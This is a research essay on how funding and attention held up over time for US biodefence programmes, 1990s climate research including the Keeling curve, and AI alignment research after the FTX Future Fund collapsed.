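In 2003 the Bush administration launched BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect a biological attack on a city. Workers collect the filters by hand and take them to a laboratory, and results can take up to 36 hours. The programme cost $87 million in 2014 and had produced 149 false positives since it began, according to WUSF (2015). The tests did not reliably distinguish dangerous germs from harmless ones.

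The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security had no adequate way to test whether BioWatch would detect an attack. "You can't claim it works," GAO's chief scientist, Timothy Persons, told the Los Angeles Times (*U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can't be counted on, government watchdog finds*, 2015). The department disputed parts of this account and called BioWatch a critical part of the country's defences (Naylor, 2015), but it accepted all four of GAO's recommendations.

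BioWatch, the Department of Homeland Security's system for detecting airborne pathogens, served only biodefence and had little evidence in its favour. Its budget still rose from about $85 million in 2007 to $112 million in 2012, by Sell and Watson's figures. Over the same period, funding for the department's other strictly biodefence work fell from $228 million to $106 million. Most of that work was research, which might have produced a better detector.

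DHS tried to develop an automated version of BioWatch but gave up in April 2014, and in 2021 GAO reported that it was still having difficulty finding a suitable replacement. Ahead of the 2026 World Cup, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a panel outside government, warned that sick people arriving at hospitals would probably raise the alarm before BioWatch did, according to HSToday's *DHS BioWatch Can and Should Be Replaced Within Months, Report Urges*.

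Carpenter and Lewis argue that politicians learn about a programme from its failures. This is one explanation for the detection programme's long life, since a detector for attacks that never come has few chances to fail in a way the public notices. Cancelling it would also look terrible if an attack came the next year. For both reasons, the programme's survival is very weak evidence of its value.

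A missed target can make research look less useful than it was. In October 2002 Anthony Fauci, then NIAID's director, set a goal of producing a vaccine and two kinds of drug for each of about two dozen bioweapons diseases within ten years. Scientific American found that six years later companies were manufacturing none of them. But some of the government's research on infectious disease proved useful in 2020. Sharfstein and Lurie trace the rapid arrival of COVID-19 vaccines partly to earlier work on SARS, a related coronavirus, and partly to the search for better flu vaccines, which helped to develop mRNA technology. SARS and flu occur naturally, and both were on NIAID's biodefence list. A 2008 review limited to finished products against anthrax or plague would not have counted this work.

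### Money between crises

The US government's interest in epidemics rose and fell with each outbreak. Federal funding for a Zika vaccine stopped once that epidemic subsided. The National Security Council set up a unit for health security and biodefence in 2015, after the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The administration had largely disbanded it by 2018, according to *The Covid-19 pandemic in the United States*.

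Private donors also funded biosecurity policy analysts. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation supported this work from 2000 until about 2011. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, became a leading donor later in the 2010s, and in 2017 it gave $16 million to the Center for Health Security, which had by then moved to Johns Hopkins University. The grant was large for a policy centre but tiny compared with the federal biodefence budget of several billion dollars a year. It could pay analysts to keep counting budgets and drafting proposals, but it couldn't replace a vaccine programme. Private funding also made the analysts dependent on very few donors, a weakness they share with alignment researchers.

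Persistence of this kind can eventually lead to legislation. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which also relies on private money, had been working for eleven years when George (2025) testified to Congress on its behalf. By then, Congress had included some of its recommendations in bills on other subjects, including farming and intelligence. A defence act for 2025 requires the Defence Department to review its biodefence work in 2026 and 2029, whether or not people are worried about bioterrorism then.

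### COVID-19 and after

The pandemic brought far more money than the anthrax letters had, but much of it was temporary. A 2020 law gave more than $130 billion to hospitals and other health care providers. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* contrasts such one-off payments with the hospital preparedness grants, which kept shrinking, and predicts a brief gain in resilience followed by a steady loss. In October 2024, Trust for America's Health, a public health policy group, described a return to a "boom-and-bust cycle".

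Drug and vaccine development kept more of its gains. BARDA's funding rose from $415 million in 2014 to $1.015 billion in 2025, and BioShield's rose from $255 million to $825 million, though some of that growth came before the pandemic. The preparedness grants did not recover in the same way, even though the pandemic had exposed severe weaknesses in health departments. Sharfstein and Lurie see the same pattern after earlier outbreaks, when the government paid for new tests, drugs and vaccines but generally not for the staff and data systems needed to get them to people.

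For 2026, President Donald Trump's administration proposed cutting preparedness grants to health departments by 52%, according to ASPPH's *Friday Letter*, a newsletter for schools of public health. Congress rejected many of the deepest cuts and kept the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which makes these grants, at about $9.1 billion. Protecting the budget was not enough to keep experienced staff. Trust for America's Health reports in *Chronic Underinvestment and Recent Disruptions Have Weakened U.S. Public Health System* (2026) that by May 2026 the agency had lost around 3,600 staff, or 28% of its workforce, since late 2024. Grants also arrived late or stopped partway through.

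ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* would end the $240 million in hospital preparedness grants and reduce BioShield to $725 million. BARDA's funding would fall from $1.05 billion to $654 million, although about $105 million of the difference is salaries and expenses that would move to another budget line. The "Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense" line would grow from $10 million to $327 million, but most of the increase is for making medicines and their ingredients in the United States, so its growth is a misleading measure of biodefence spending.

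## How did climate research fare in the 1990s?

Climate research in the 1990s is a harder test of what survives than anthrax defense, because the subject lost the public's attention and also had determined opponents. Few people in Washington objected in principle to protecting Americans from anthrax.

### The fall in attention

Global warming became a major public issue in the United States in the summer of 1988, during record heat and a drought that left barges struggling to navigate the Mississippi. James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist, told reporters that the greenhouse effect had already arrived. Scientists had been giving similar warnings for years, with little response. In *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem*, Ungar (1992) argues that the drought frightened people enough to make them listen, and that they became less receptive as the fear wore off.

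*Global Environmental Change in the News* (Mazur, 1998) reports that climate change, ozone loss, rainforest destruction and extinctions were prominent in American news from 1987 to 1990. Coverage then fell and recovered little between 1992 and 1996, although global warming was getting worse and the White House was more sympathetic, at least in public. Articles about global warming in magazines, on the United Press International newswire and in the journal *Science* peaked between 1989 and 1991, then fell quickly, though not to their pre-1988 level. Smaller revivals followed around 1995 and 1997, the year of the Kyoto climate conference.

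Congress lost interest too. *Government* (2026), part of Spencer Weart's history of climate science for the American Institute of Physics, reports that climate bills reached a record number in 1988 and that hearings and other congressional activity peaked in 1989. By the mid-1990s members were introducing almost no climate bills. Before 1990 the expert witnesses at hearings had generally agreed that warming was a growing threat, but afterwards Republicans kept inviting the same half-dozen or so scientists who doubted it.

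### What happened to the money

Research spending moved in the opposite direction. In 1990 Congress passed the Global Change Research Act, which established the US Global Change Research Program to coordinate federal research on the climate, the ozone layer, the oceans and ecosystems. The participating agencies report their spending on this research, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* (2025) converts the figures into 2023 dollars.

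| Reported spending ($ millions, 2023 prices) | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | 763 | 1,589 | 1,350 | 1,597 |
| National Science Foundation | 86 | 255 | 384 | 267 |
| Department of Energy | 78 | 154 | 205 | 278 |
| Department of Commerce (mainly weather and oceans) | 28 | 91 | 434 | 333 |
| Department of Health and Human Services | – | 62 | 5 | 11 |
| All others | 73 | 140 | 290 | 191 |
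| Total | 1,028 | 2,291 | 2,668 | 2,677 |

The total more than doubled between 1990 and 2000, while journalists and legislators were losing interest. Climate research itself grew less, and it's hard to say how much less.

Some of the increase was relabelling, since according to AIP a good part of the new programme's budget was existing money that agencies had reclassified. Most of the programme's starting total in 1990 must also have paid for work broader than climate research. One pessimistic estimate put the Reagan administration's spending on research directly about global warming at under $50 million a year, and the 1990 total was several times that even after inflation.

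The health department's figures are even stranger. *US Global Change Research Program*, a Clinton administration briefing by Bierbaum, Backlund and Bassow (1998), put the department's contribution at $4 million in 1998. Two years later it was $62 million in 2023 dollars, and by 2010 it had dropped to $5 million. Officials probably changed what they counted, rather than expanding the research that much and then cutting it.

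Satellites were the largest item. In the 1998 briefing, NASA's "space" line is $1,092 million, 58% of the programme. NASA wanted these satellites for many purposes besides studying global change. The plans were also too ambitious, and Congress cut the agency's overall budget year after year, so the observing system turned out far worse than scientists had expected in the 1980s. It still collected useful data on subjects ranging from ozone to tropical deforestation.

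Without NASA, reported spending rose from $265 million in 1990 to $702 million in 2000. It grew faster than NASA's, and leaving out the health department as well makes little difference. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for a lot of university research, tripled its contribution. Some of that increase came from growth in the foundation's entire budget, which doubled between 1985 and 2000. But climate research probably grew in real terms during a decade when the public took little interest in it.

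Most of the growth in the programme's budget came early. In nominal terms, it passed $1 billion in 1991 and reached $1.8 billion by 1995. In 1998 it was still below $1.9 billion, so it had not kept up with inflation for three years. The budget changed little for many years after 2000, and the 2020 total was only 17% above the 2000 total in real terms. That comparison is doubtful, because the Congressional Research Service notes that the accounts leave out the cost of satellite systems, which the 1998 figures clearly include.

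The pattern looks more like the jump and plateau that Baumgartner and Jones describe than the slow decline that Downs's theory suggests. Federal funding for meteorological research had followed a similar path a generation earlier. It grew sixfold in real terms between 1958 and 1967, after Sputnik alarmed Americans, then barely kept ahead of inflation for the next two decades. Climate modelers kept their gains because their work had its own line in the budget of the new National Center for Atmospheric Research.

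Reported spending jumped again in 2021, by 36%. The NSF and the Department of the Interior account for nearly two-thirds of that increase, and each more than doubled its figure that year, so relabelling probably explains part of this jump too.

### Research as a compromise

A Democratic Congress passed the 1990 Act unanimously, and a Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed it. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar who wrote his doctoral thesis on the Act, explains in The Honest Broker's *Trump Comes for Climate Research* (2025) that its supporters had different reasons for backing it. Scientists hoped for more money. White House budget officials wanted better control over climate spending, which was growing quickly in several agencies. Democrats thought the research might lead to action on emissions, and Republicans thought it could replace such action.

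AIP gives much the same account. The outcry of 1988 forced politicians to do something visible, and most were unwilling to regulate fossil fuels but could promise more research. Scientific uncertainty was useful as an argument both against regulation and for paying scientists to reduce the uncertainty. A White House memorandum, released by accident, advised officials to respond to public concern by raising "the many uncertainties".

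Thirteen years after the Act, Pielke and his colleague Dan Sarewitz concluded that the real winners had been scientists and the Republicans who preferred research to action on energy. They thought the research was unlikely to tell decision-makers what they needed to know. Pielke recalls that people yelled at them when they presented this argument to a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Their judgement was harsh, but a panel that reviewed American climate studies in 1998 also found that they concentrated on costly satellites at the expense of other approaches. Ozone research under the same programme did help governments to act, by identifying the chemicals responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole, but in that case manufacturers had found that they could profitably switch to other chemicals.

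The programme's structure also made the research hard to cut. Congress funds each agency directly, and the programme has no authority over the agencies' budgets. By 2025 it covered 15 agencies and departments. Ending federal climate research would have meant winning a separate argument over each budget, often against people who wanted the same data for other reasons. Forecasts of El Niño, for example, help farmers and water managers. The coordinating office was tiny, with a budget of $8.1 million in 2020 and a staff of 25 contractors and three employees on loan from agencies in 2022. This structure also left nobody in charge of the whole effort, and expert panels repeatedly complained about poor coordination.

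The Act therefore protected research less than one might expect. It requires a research plan, an annual report and, at least every four years, an assessment of how global change affects the country, but it doesn't require any particular amount of research. Even the assessments came late. The first appeared in 2000, and President George W. Bush's staff suppressed it and forbade government scientists to refer to it. The second appeared only in 2009, after a federal court had ruled that the delay broke the law. The Act did give outsiders grounds to sue, as another statute had in 1973, when a lawsuit saved the antipoverty office.

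Bush's administration also renamed the programme, narrowed its focus to scientific uncertainties and effects on energy production, and did not increase its research budgets. The Obama administration restored the old name.

### Why understanding outlasted solutions

Research on replacing fossil fuels fared much worse. Federal support for basic research on alternatives, such as solar energy and conservation, peaked in 1980 after the oil crisis and then fell sharply, according to AIP. Government funding stagnated at a low level, while private investment in energy research kept declining into the next century.

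Climate science and alternative energy make an imperfect comparison, because alternative energy surged and collapsed before most Americans had heard of global warming. Still, the alarm about global warming in 1988 did much more for climate science than for alternative energy, which is puzzling because new sources of energy were the more direct answer to the problem.

Climate science probably fared better than clean energy research partly because it threatened fewer people. Cheap solar power takes customers away from coal companies in a way that a better climate model doesn't, and those companies and their allies had a lot of influence. In 1993 President Bill Clinton proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, which narrowly passed the House of Representatives, died in the Senate, and helped Republicans win the 1994 elections. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 to reject any climate treaty that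 set no limits for developing countries. Although neither vote was about research, politicians who watched them had little reason to champion a rival to fossil fuels.

How each kind of research fared also depended on its other uses. Climate scientists' satellites and models were useful for studying weather, oceans and ozone, which people still cared about when global warming was out of the news. The main other use of alternative energy was to replace expensive imported oil, and that mattered much less once oil became cheap again in the 1980s. As in biodefence, having several purposes helps a programme only while somebody still cares about at least one of them.

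Supporting research was not always safe, however. In 1981 the new Reagan administration saw work on carbon dioxide as a step towards regulation and planned to cut it heavily. After Hansen's findings made the front page of the *New York Times*, the Department of Energy withdrew money it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people. Al Gore, then a congressman, helped to organise hearings on the cuts, and the press coverage embarrassed the administration into dropping the worst of them. Several important programmes still ended. Opponents of regulation have thus had reason to fund climate research as an alternative to action, but also to cut it because it could lead to action. Their choice seems to depend on how soon they expect the findings to harm their interests.

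The preference for understanding climate change over developing solutions didn't last, either. Between 1995 and 2015, the Global Change Research Program's spending grew only slightly in real terms, while spending on technology to reduce emissions more than doubled. In 2009, Congress passed an $800 billion package to revive the economy that included about $26 billion for climate work, far more than it had ever provided. Low-carbon technology was again funded for a second purpose, this time economic recovery.

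### One measurement and its many patrons

The best evidence that stubborn researchers matter comes from a much smaller programme. In March 1958 Charles David Keeling of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California began measuring carbon dioxide in the air at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii. The steadily rising line on his graph, the Keeling curve, became the best-known evidence that people were changing the atmosphere. In the 1960s the measurements cost roughly $100,000 a year. AIP's *Money for Keeling* (2024) describes how he and his supporters repeatedly struggled to raise even that.

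Keeling's first funders supported him for reasons other than climate research. A foundation that car and oil companies had created to study smog paid for his early survey of California's air. The Atomic Energy Commission supported him because it was interested in atmospheric isotopes, including those from its own bomb tests. The International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research effort with both scientific and Cold War motives, paid for the instruments at Mauna Loa. When that money ran low in November 1958, a senior colleague, Hans Suess, gave up about $10,000 intended for his own work so that the measurements could continue.

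The NSF then took over much of the cost, but in the early 1960s Congress cut science budgets. Keeling had to abandon his costly Antarctic monitoring, and in spring 1964 the instrument at Mauna Loa broke down, leaving a gap that is still visible on the graph of its measurements.

The environmental movement helped for a while. Federal funding for monitoring climate change quadrupled between 1971 and 1975. In 1973 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) took over the observatory and saved it from another round of cuts. But the NSF wanted to pay for discoveries, and Keeling wanted to go on measuring the same thing. One NSF manager demanded two discoveries a year from him as a condition of funding, according to *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025). Officials also asked him to separate his basic research from the routine monitoring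 so that another agency could pay for the monitoring, but he didn't reply.

By early 1981 Keeling seemed to have run out of sponsors. The NSF had decided to stop funding his routine measurements, and NOAA officials were tired of his demands and wanted to do the monitoring without him. The director of Scripps appealed personally to a senior official at the Department of Energy, who agreed to pay. Reagan's appointees then tried to end that funding. After Gore's hearings, the department kept its carbon dioxide monitoring but lost the rest of its pioneering climate programme. In 1982 a research institute funded by the electric power industry provided an unexpected grant. Other supporters over the years have included United Nations agencies, the oil company BP and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences.

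The Keeling Curve's fame did little to secure its funding. Keeling died in 2005, and his son Ralph, also a geochemist at Scripps, took over the carbon dioxide work. Ralph Keeling received some $700,000 a year for it from the NSF and the Department of Energy until about 2010, when the NSF stopped paying. Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements* describes how he cut staff and kept the programme going on about half as much. A public appeal had brought in only a few small donations by November 2013, although AIP says a later stage of the appeal covered salaries until the publicity attracted other money.

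Earth Networks, an atmospheric monitoring company, briefly looked like another possible source of support. It installed a sensor at Mauna Loa that reduced Scripps's costs, and in 2011 it announced plans for a worldwide network of 100 greenhouse gas stations. But commercial demand depended on political attention, and two years later, with climate regulation stalled in Washington, the company was running 25 stations and had no significant customers.

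Keeling's persistence mattered. Roger Revelle, who had hired him at Scripps, said that Keeling wanted to measure carbon dioxide "in his belly". But Scripps also gave his group salaries and facilities, partly from state money and endowments, so he had somewhere to work while he looked for the next grant. The curve is also famous partly because it survived. Scientists had to interrupt other important series when their funding ran out, and by 2013 NOAA had shut down monitoring at ten sites. A fair test of how much persistence matters would have to include equally persistent people whose measurements ended, and hardly anyone has heard of them.

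A field like this can also fail for lack of people. Morgan and Keeling think fewer than 30 researchers make sustained measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide, and few graduate students want to learn how. Someone who starts today may wait years for a publishable result.

### The law and the people in 2025 and 2026

The Global Change Research Act faced its most serious test after President Donald Trump returned to office. In April 2025 his administration reportedly cancelled the contract that supplied most of the coordinating office's staff. It also dismissed the people writing the sixth national assessment. By July the programme's website was down, though Congress hadn't repealed or amended the Act.

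Pielke objected at the time to reports that the programme had lost its funding. He pointed out that the administration had cancelled a contract with a consultancy, but the agencies still had billions of dollars for research, and somebody else could produce an assessment quite cheaply. What happens to the office that coordinates research need not happen to the research itself. But the agencies were under pressure too. In May 2025 Morgan and Ralph Keeling reported large-scale firings at NOAA and a plan to close its research office, which they said would probably end the Keeling curve. The curve continued for at least another year. Viste's *Counting his years in CO2* (September 2026) described a record nearly seventy years long.

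The loss of the coordinating office also makes any damage to research harder to measure. The last spending totals the programme published are for 2023, so if agencies have cut their climate work since then, no published total shows it.

Some of the office's work moved outside government. The programme used to nominate American scientists for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. In April 2025 a new academic alliance, hosted by the American Geophysical Union, began calling for nominations. This small handover depended on scientists willing to do the work without the government.

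In July 2026, Waldman (2026) reported in *The administration has a new climate change office* that the administration had reconstituted the government's own office under Matthew Wielicki, a critic of climate science. The programme kept its name and legal basis, so it would count as a survivor in a list of federal programmes, but it had largely ended in 2025 if survival means the same people still doing the same work. The Act had made the programme difficult to abolish but left the president's staff free to decide who would run it.

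The new leadership turned first to the previous assessment, from 2023. On 25 August 2026 the programme and the White House science office proposed adding caveats that call its worst-case projections "implausible". Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study*, object that the proposal has no similar caveat for the most optimistic projections. Kopp (2026), a climate scientist at Rutgers University, accepts in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* that nobody should treat the highest-emission scenarios as the expected future, but still wants the government to withdraw the whole proposal and address the question in the sixth assessment, as the Act provides. In September Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked the White House to remove Wielicki.

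The legal deadline for the sixth assessment is 2027. The team that the administration dismissed had been planning to publish it in 2028.

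## Have attention and money for alignment risen and fallen together?

Alignment research gained money in 2025 while losing attention. American climate research did the same in the 1990s, when the public was losing interest in the climate. The opposite happened to alignment research in 2023, when attention rose steeply just after one of the field's largest donors had gone bankrupt.

### Attention, from Bletchley to Paris and back

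*Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes what followed OpenAI's release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within four months, 58% of American adults had heard of it, and a prominent open letter had called for a pause in training more powerful systems. By late May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive had testified to Congress and warned of human extinction. The G7 drew up a code of conduct that year asking AI companies to invest in safety research. In November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks, according to *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a history of the field built on a database of 323 events.

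France renamed the third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit and used it to announce investments of more than €100 billion. The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement, and the American vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety". Four months later the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI that didn't contain the word "safety". Britain and the United States also removed the word from the names of their AI safety institutes.

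Kraus attributes much of this to President Trump's return, but France had changed its position earlier. It had proposed extending the European Union's AI Act to general-purpose models, but about 18 months later, in late 2023, it was resisting such rules along with Germany and Italy. In between, a French start-up called Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former minister, was warning that the cost of compliance could kill it. Around the time of the Bletchley summit, France seems to have reached the third stage of Downs's cycle, in which people notice who would have to pay for a solution.

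Attention to AI itself did not fall in 2025. Governments discussed it often, but mostly in terms of growth, energy and competition with China. The public was fairly quiet. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, noted that major technical advances were getting little coverage. In a 2024 survey, 75% of American adults preferred safe development to racing to build extremely powerful AI. Polls like this one are a poor measure of attention, because people can hold firm opinions about subjects they rarely think about.

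Attention to the dangers of AI came back in 2026. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay from the middle of the year, counts 40 sitting members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). That is about 7% of Congress, up from a handful of members in early 2023. The essay puts the doubling time at about 5.5 months, but that rate can only hold for part of the period, because growing from four members to 40 in about 40 months means doubling about once a year. The count is also poor evidence of whether attention fell in 2025, because it includes every sitting member who has ever spoken about these topics and would hardly have changed that year even if all of them had stopped.

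According to the essay, polls that ask people about AI show rising concern, but AI barely appears in most polls that ask which issues matter most, although it is climbing fast in those too.

Much of the new attention is not about alignment. The essay's author, who runs an advocacy think tank and admits to an interest in the matter, searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The most recent G7 meeting gave priority to child safety. This may be because, as Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience*, politicians take up AI when it suits a cause they already have, as Senator Bernie Sanders did by adding it to his long campaign against corporate power. If so, a surge of interest in AI could lead to a lot of spending on jobs or children's welfare and very little on alignment research.

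### Counting the money

The money is harder to follow because no two counts use the same definition. Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people) in 2024. The *Genealogy* counts only technical safety and gives about $28 million for the same donor and year. For 2025, the donor reports $351 million, while Manifund counts $400 million from the donor's public grants. Changes within one series are therefore better evidence of funding trends than comparisons between two.

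| Source of money | Estimate | Method and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025, over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Its own total of commitments; a three-year grant counts entirely in its first year |
| Other donors on Manifund's list | Roughly $150 million in 2025, nearly $800 million expected in 2026 | Public statements and best guesses; some money appears twice as it passes between funders |
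| Governments | About $340 million announced by mid-2026, over several years | The sum of eight programmes in the *Genealogy*; includes whole institutes as well as research grants |

The table leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety staff. Fox tried to include it in a worldwide total for early 2025 and arrived at an upper limit of $400 million. That figure combines an estimate of $176 million a year for donors, companies and universities, $100 million for government institutes, and a generous margin for error. Coefficient Giving alone committed nearly $400 million in 2025, though to a wider range of work than Fox had in mind.

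The *Genealogy* concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its count of published grants supports this, but Coefficient Giving's own totals don't. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million across 2024 and 2025, more than all eight government programmes had announced over a much longer period. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

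The Future Fund opened in late February 2022 as part of the charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It aimed to spend up to $1 billion that year (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*). By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*). AI accounted for 76 of these but only $20 million of the money.

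The fund gave more than 100 outsiders, whom it called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours. Regrantors made 60 of the 76 AI grants, worth $11 million. Across all causes, about two-thirds of their grants were for less than $50,000. Many went to individuals, such as $3,000 to $20,000 for students who wanted to spend a summer on AI safety. A few were much larger, such as $5 million for Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model. The fund also gave $1.5 million, through a separate open call for applications, to support a Cornell mathematician's group in alignment theory. *How FTX's collapse impacts AI* also lists $1.25 million for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

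By August the fund had given AI safety roughly $32 million by the *Genealogy*'s broader estimate, or $18.7 million counting only grants traced by name. The *Genealogy* greatly exaggerates the loss to AI safety by comparing the smaller figure with a launch pledge of about $160 million and treating the difference as money that never arrived. That pledge is close to what the fund had already spent or was about to spend on all causes by June. FTX also spent $500 million on shares in Anthropic, but this was an investment rather than a grant for safety research.

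FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff resigned that week and warned that the fund would probably not be able to honour many of its commitments. Some grantees had made plans around money that never came. Others had the money but were afraid to spend it, because a bankruptcy court can order recipients to return payments for the benefit of creditors. Howcroft found academics in both positions and a Cambridge student who dropped out when a grant fell through.

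The lawyers for the bankrupt company listed more than 1,200 donations and pursued the largest first. By 2024 they had recovered about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to *FTX Examiner Report*, a note by Open Philanthropy's legal team. That is about twice the highest estimate of what the Future Fund gave to AI safety, so much of it must have come from charities with other aims. Effective Ventures, an umbrella charity for the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most useful ways to do good, made one of the largest repayments. It returned $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to *EV updates*. Nover reported in *Hard Numbers* that the lawyers also looked into recovering $6.5 million from the Center for AI Safety.

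Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, was the obvious funder to step in, but its available assets fell by about half in 2022, largely because Meta's share price dropped. In the same month that it invited applications from the Future Fund's grantees, it paused most new commitments to work on AI risk, pandemics and related subjects.

The pause lasted a month or two. *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (Karnofsky, 2023) explains how Open Philanthropy set its new standard. Staff ranked nearly every grant it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX. They estimated how much they could spend each year if their capital had to last at least 20 to 50 years, and set the cutoff at the point in the ranking where that budget would run out. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's own past grantmaking, by value, would clearly have qualified,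 and another 30% would have qualified under certain conditions. Karnofsky still expected total spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no other funder. A weaker project could therefore lose its funding even if the total didn't fall.

### Which work stopped?

Organisations with a second large funder mostly carried on. Redwood Research, which works on controlling untrustworthy AI systems, received $6.6 million from FTX and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. The next year it received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy, so its new funding from the two sources fell by 69%. It still set out a research programme on AI control that year, which became one of the field's main agendas. The Center for AI Safety received $4 million from Open Philanthropy in April 2023, and in May it published the statement on extinction risk, which made headlines worldwide.

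Regranting also survived, on a much smaller scale. One of the larger choices by the Future Fund's regrantors had been a $1 million investment in Manifold Markets, a prediction website. In 2023 Austin Chen, formerly of Manifold Markets, founded Manifund, which also lets individual regrantors choose projects. It now distributes about $6 million a year, compared with more than $100 million the Future Fund had set aside for six months.

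Individuals probably fared worse. Open Philanthropy spent $753,162 on helping some of them through career transitions, not counting its grants to organisations. Losses among individuals are hard to count because a student who took a job at a bank instead of spending the summer on alignment research, as planned, would not appear on any list of closures. The *Genealogy* counted 427 AI safety papers posted online in 2022 and 890 in 2023, but newcomers could have written many of the 2023 papers.

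### Did both ever fall at once?

| Year | Political attention to AI's dangers | Money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Low until ChatGPT | The Future Fund opens and collapses; Open Philanthropy's assets halve |
| 2023 | High; Congress hears warnings and Britain hosts the Bletchley summit | Donors recover slowly; Britain announces £100 million for an AI taskforce |
| 2024 | Mixed; companies make commitments in Seoul, but European governments worry about costs | $168 million from Coefficient Giving |
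| 2025 | Low; Paris and the G7 emphasise opportunity | $351 million from Coefficient Giving |
| 2026 | High again, though often about other dangers | Over $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving |

The table broadly supports the idea that funding and attention for alignment have each had a trough, but never at the same time. The evidence is better for 2025. While governments were dropping the word "safety", Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled in a single consistent series, and outside groups benefited, including FAR.AI, which secured over $30 million in funding commitments that year. The number of safety papers rose by 74%.

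The case for a funding trough in 2023 is weaker. The *Genealogy* counts about $82 million in Open Philanthropy grants for technical safety in 2021, the peak year. Open Philanthropy's grants database shows about $46 million for AI safety as a whole in 2023, and it wrote at the time that its grants for catastrophic risks hadn't yet increased much. But in April 2023, amid the excitement about ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million, which was more than either sum. Total funding may therefore not have fallen, although private money for outside researchers did.

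The dividing line in 2024 is also uncertain. If the *Genealogy*'s $28 million is a fair measure, Open Philanthropy's support for technical research was still well below its peak when European governments were already losing interest in safety. The low periods for money and political attention would then have overlapped a little.

Attention and money have not risen and fallen together, partly by chance. FTX filed for bankruptcy for reasons unrelated to AI, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the exchange had failed in February 2025, its grantees would have been looking for new funders during the week of the Paris summit.

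Money and attention also diverged for better reasons. Open Philanthropy had been funding AI safety since 2015, when very few politicians were interested, and was surprised by how much the public came to care. Coefficient Giving attributes its recent growth to rapid technical progress and the AI companies' fast-growing revenue. Fox even saw an advantage in public indifference. Funding research is cheap and uncontroversial compared with regulation, so a government might agree to it when it would agree to nothing else. Fox estimated that if 11 countries with safety institutes added 1% to their research budgets and spent the increase on alignment, worldwide alignment funding would rise almost tenfold.

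Attention and money have become more closely connected since then. Rapid progress in AI frightens voters, persuades donors that the work is urgent, and raises the value of AI companies. This plausibly explains why attention and money both rose in 2026. If progress stalled and investors lost faith, public alarm and the fortunes that pay for the research could shrink in the same year.

### One large donor

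Coefficient Giving accounted for nearly three-quarters of the giving on Manifund's list in 2025, and for about 56% of the giving forecast for 2026. By a common measure of concentration, the list's eleven funders were equivalent to about 1.8 equally large funders in 2025, and the forecast for 2026 is about 2.7. The improvement comes mainly from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and the OpenAI Foundation. The forecasts for both are rough. Manifund got Longview's by doubling the growth in its reported giving between January and June.

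A dominant donor has some advantages. After FTX failed, it helped that one donor could compare hundreds of projects and fund the best. Coefficient Giving now moves quickly in ordinary times too. It took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute that will encourage mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The disadvantage is that so many researchers depend on the judgement of a few people. Coefficient Giving's staff recommend grants, but Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna decide how their own money is spent, and by 2023 they were becoming more involved. In 2024 their foundation, Good Ventures, stopped funding several smaller causes. These made up less than 5% of its giving, but the groups affected could lose most of their budgets. Smaller funders offered less protection than one might expect from their number, since about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money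 in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy.

Nuclear security lost such a donor in the MacArthur Foundation, for years the largest private funder of research and advocacy on nuclear weapons. In 2021, after reviewing its progress, the foundation decided to leave the field and gave its grantees about two years and some final grants to adjust. Nuclear war returned to the news when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, but MacArthur still left, and other donors did not fully replace its money.

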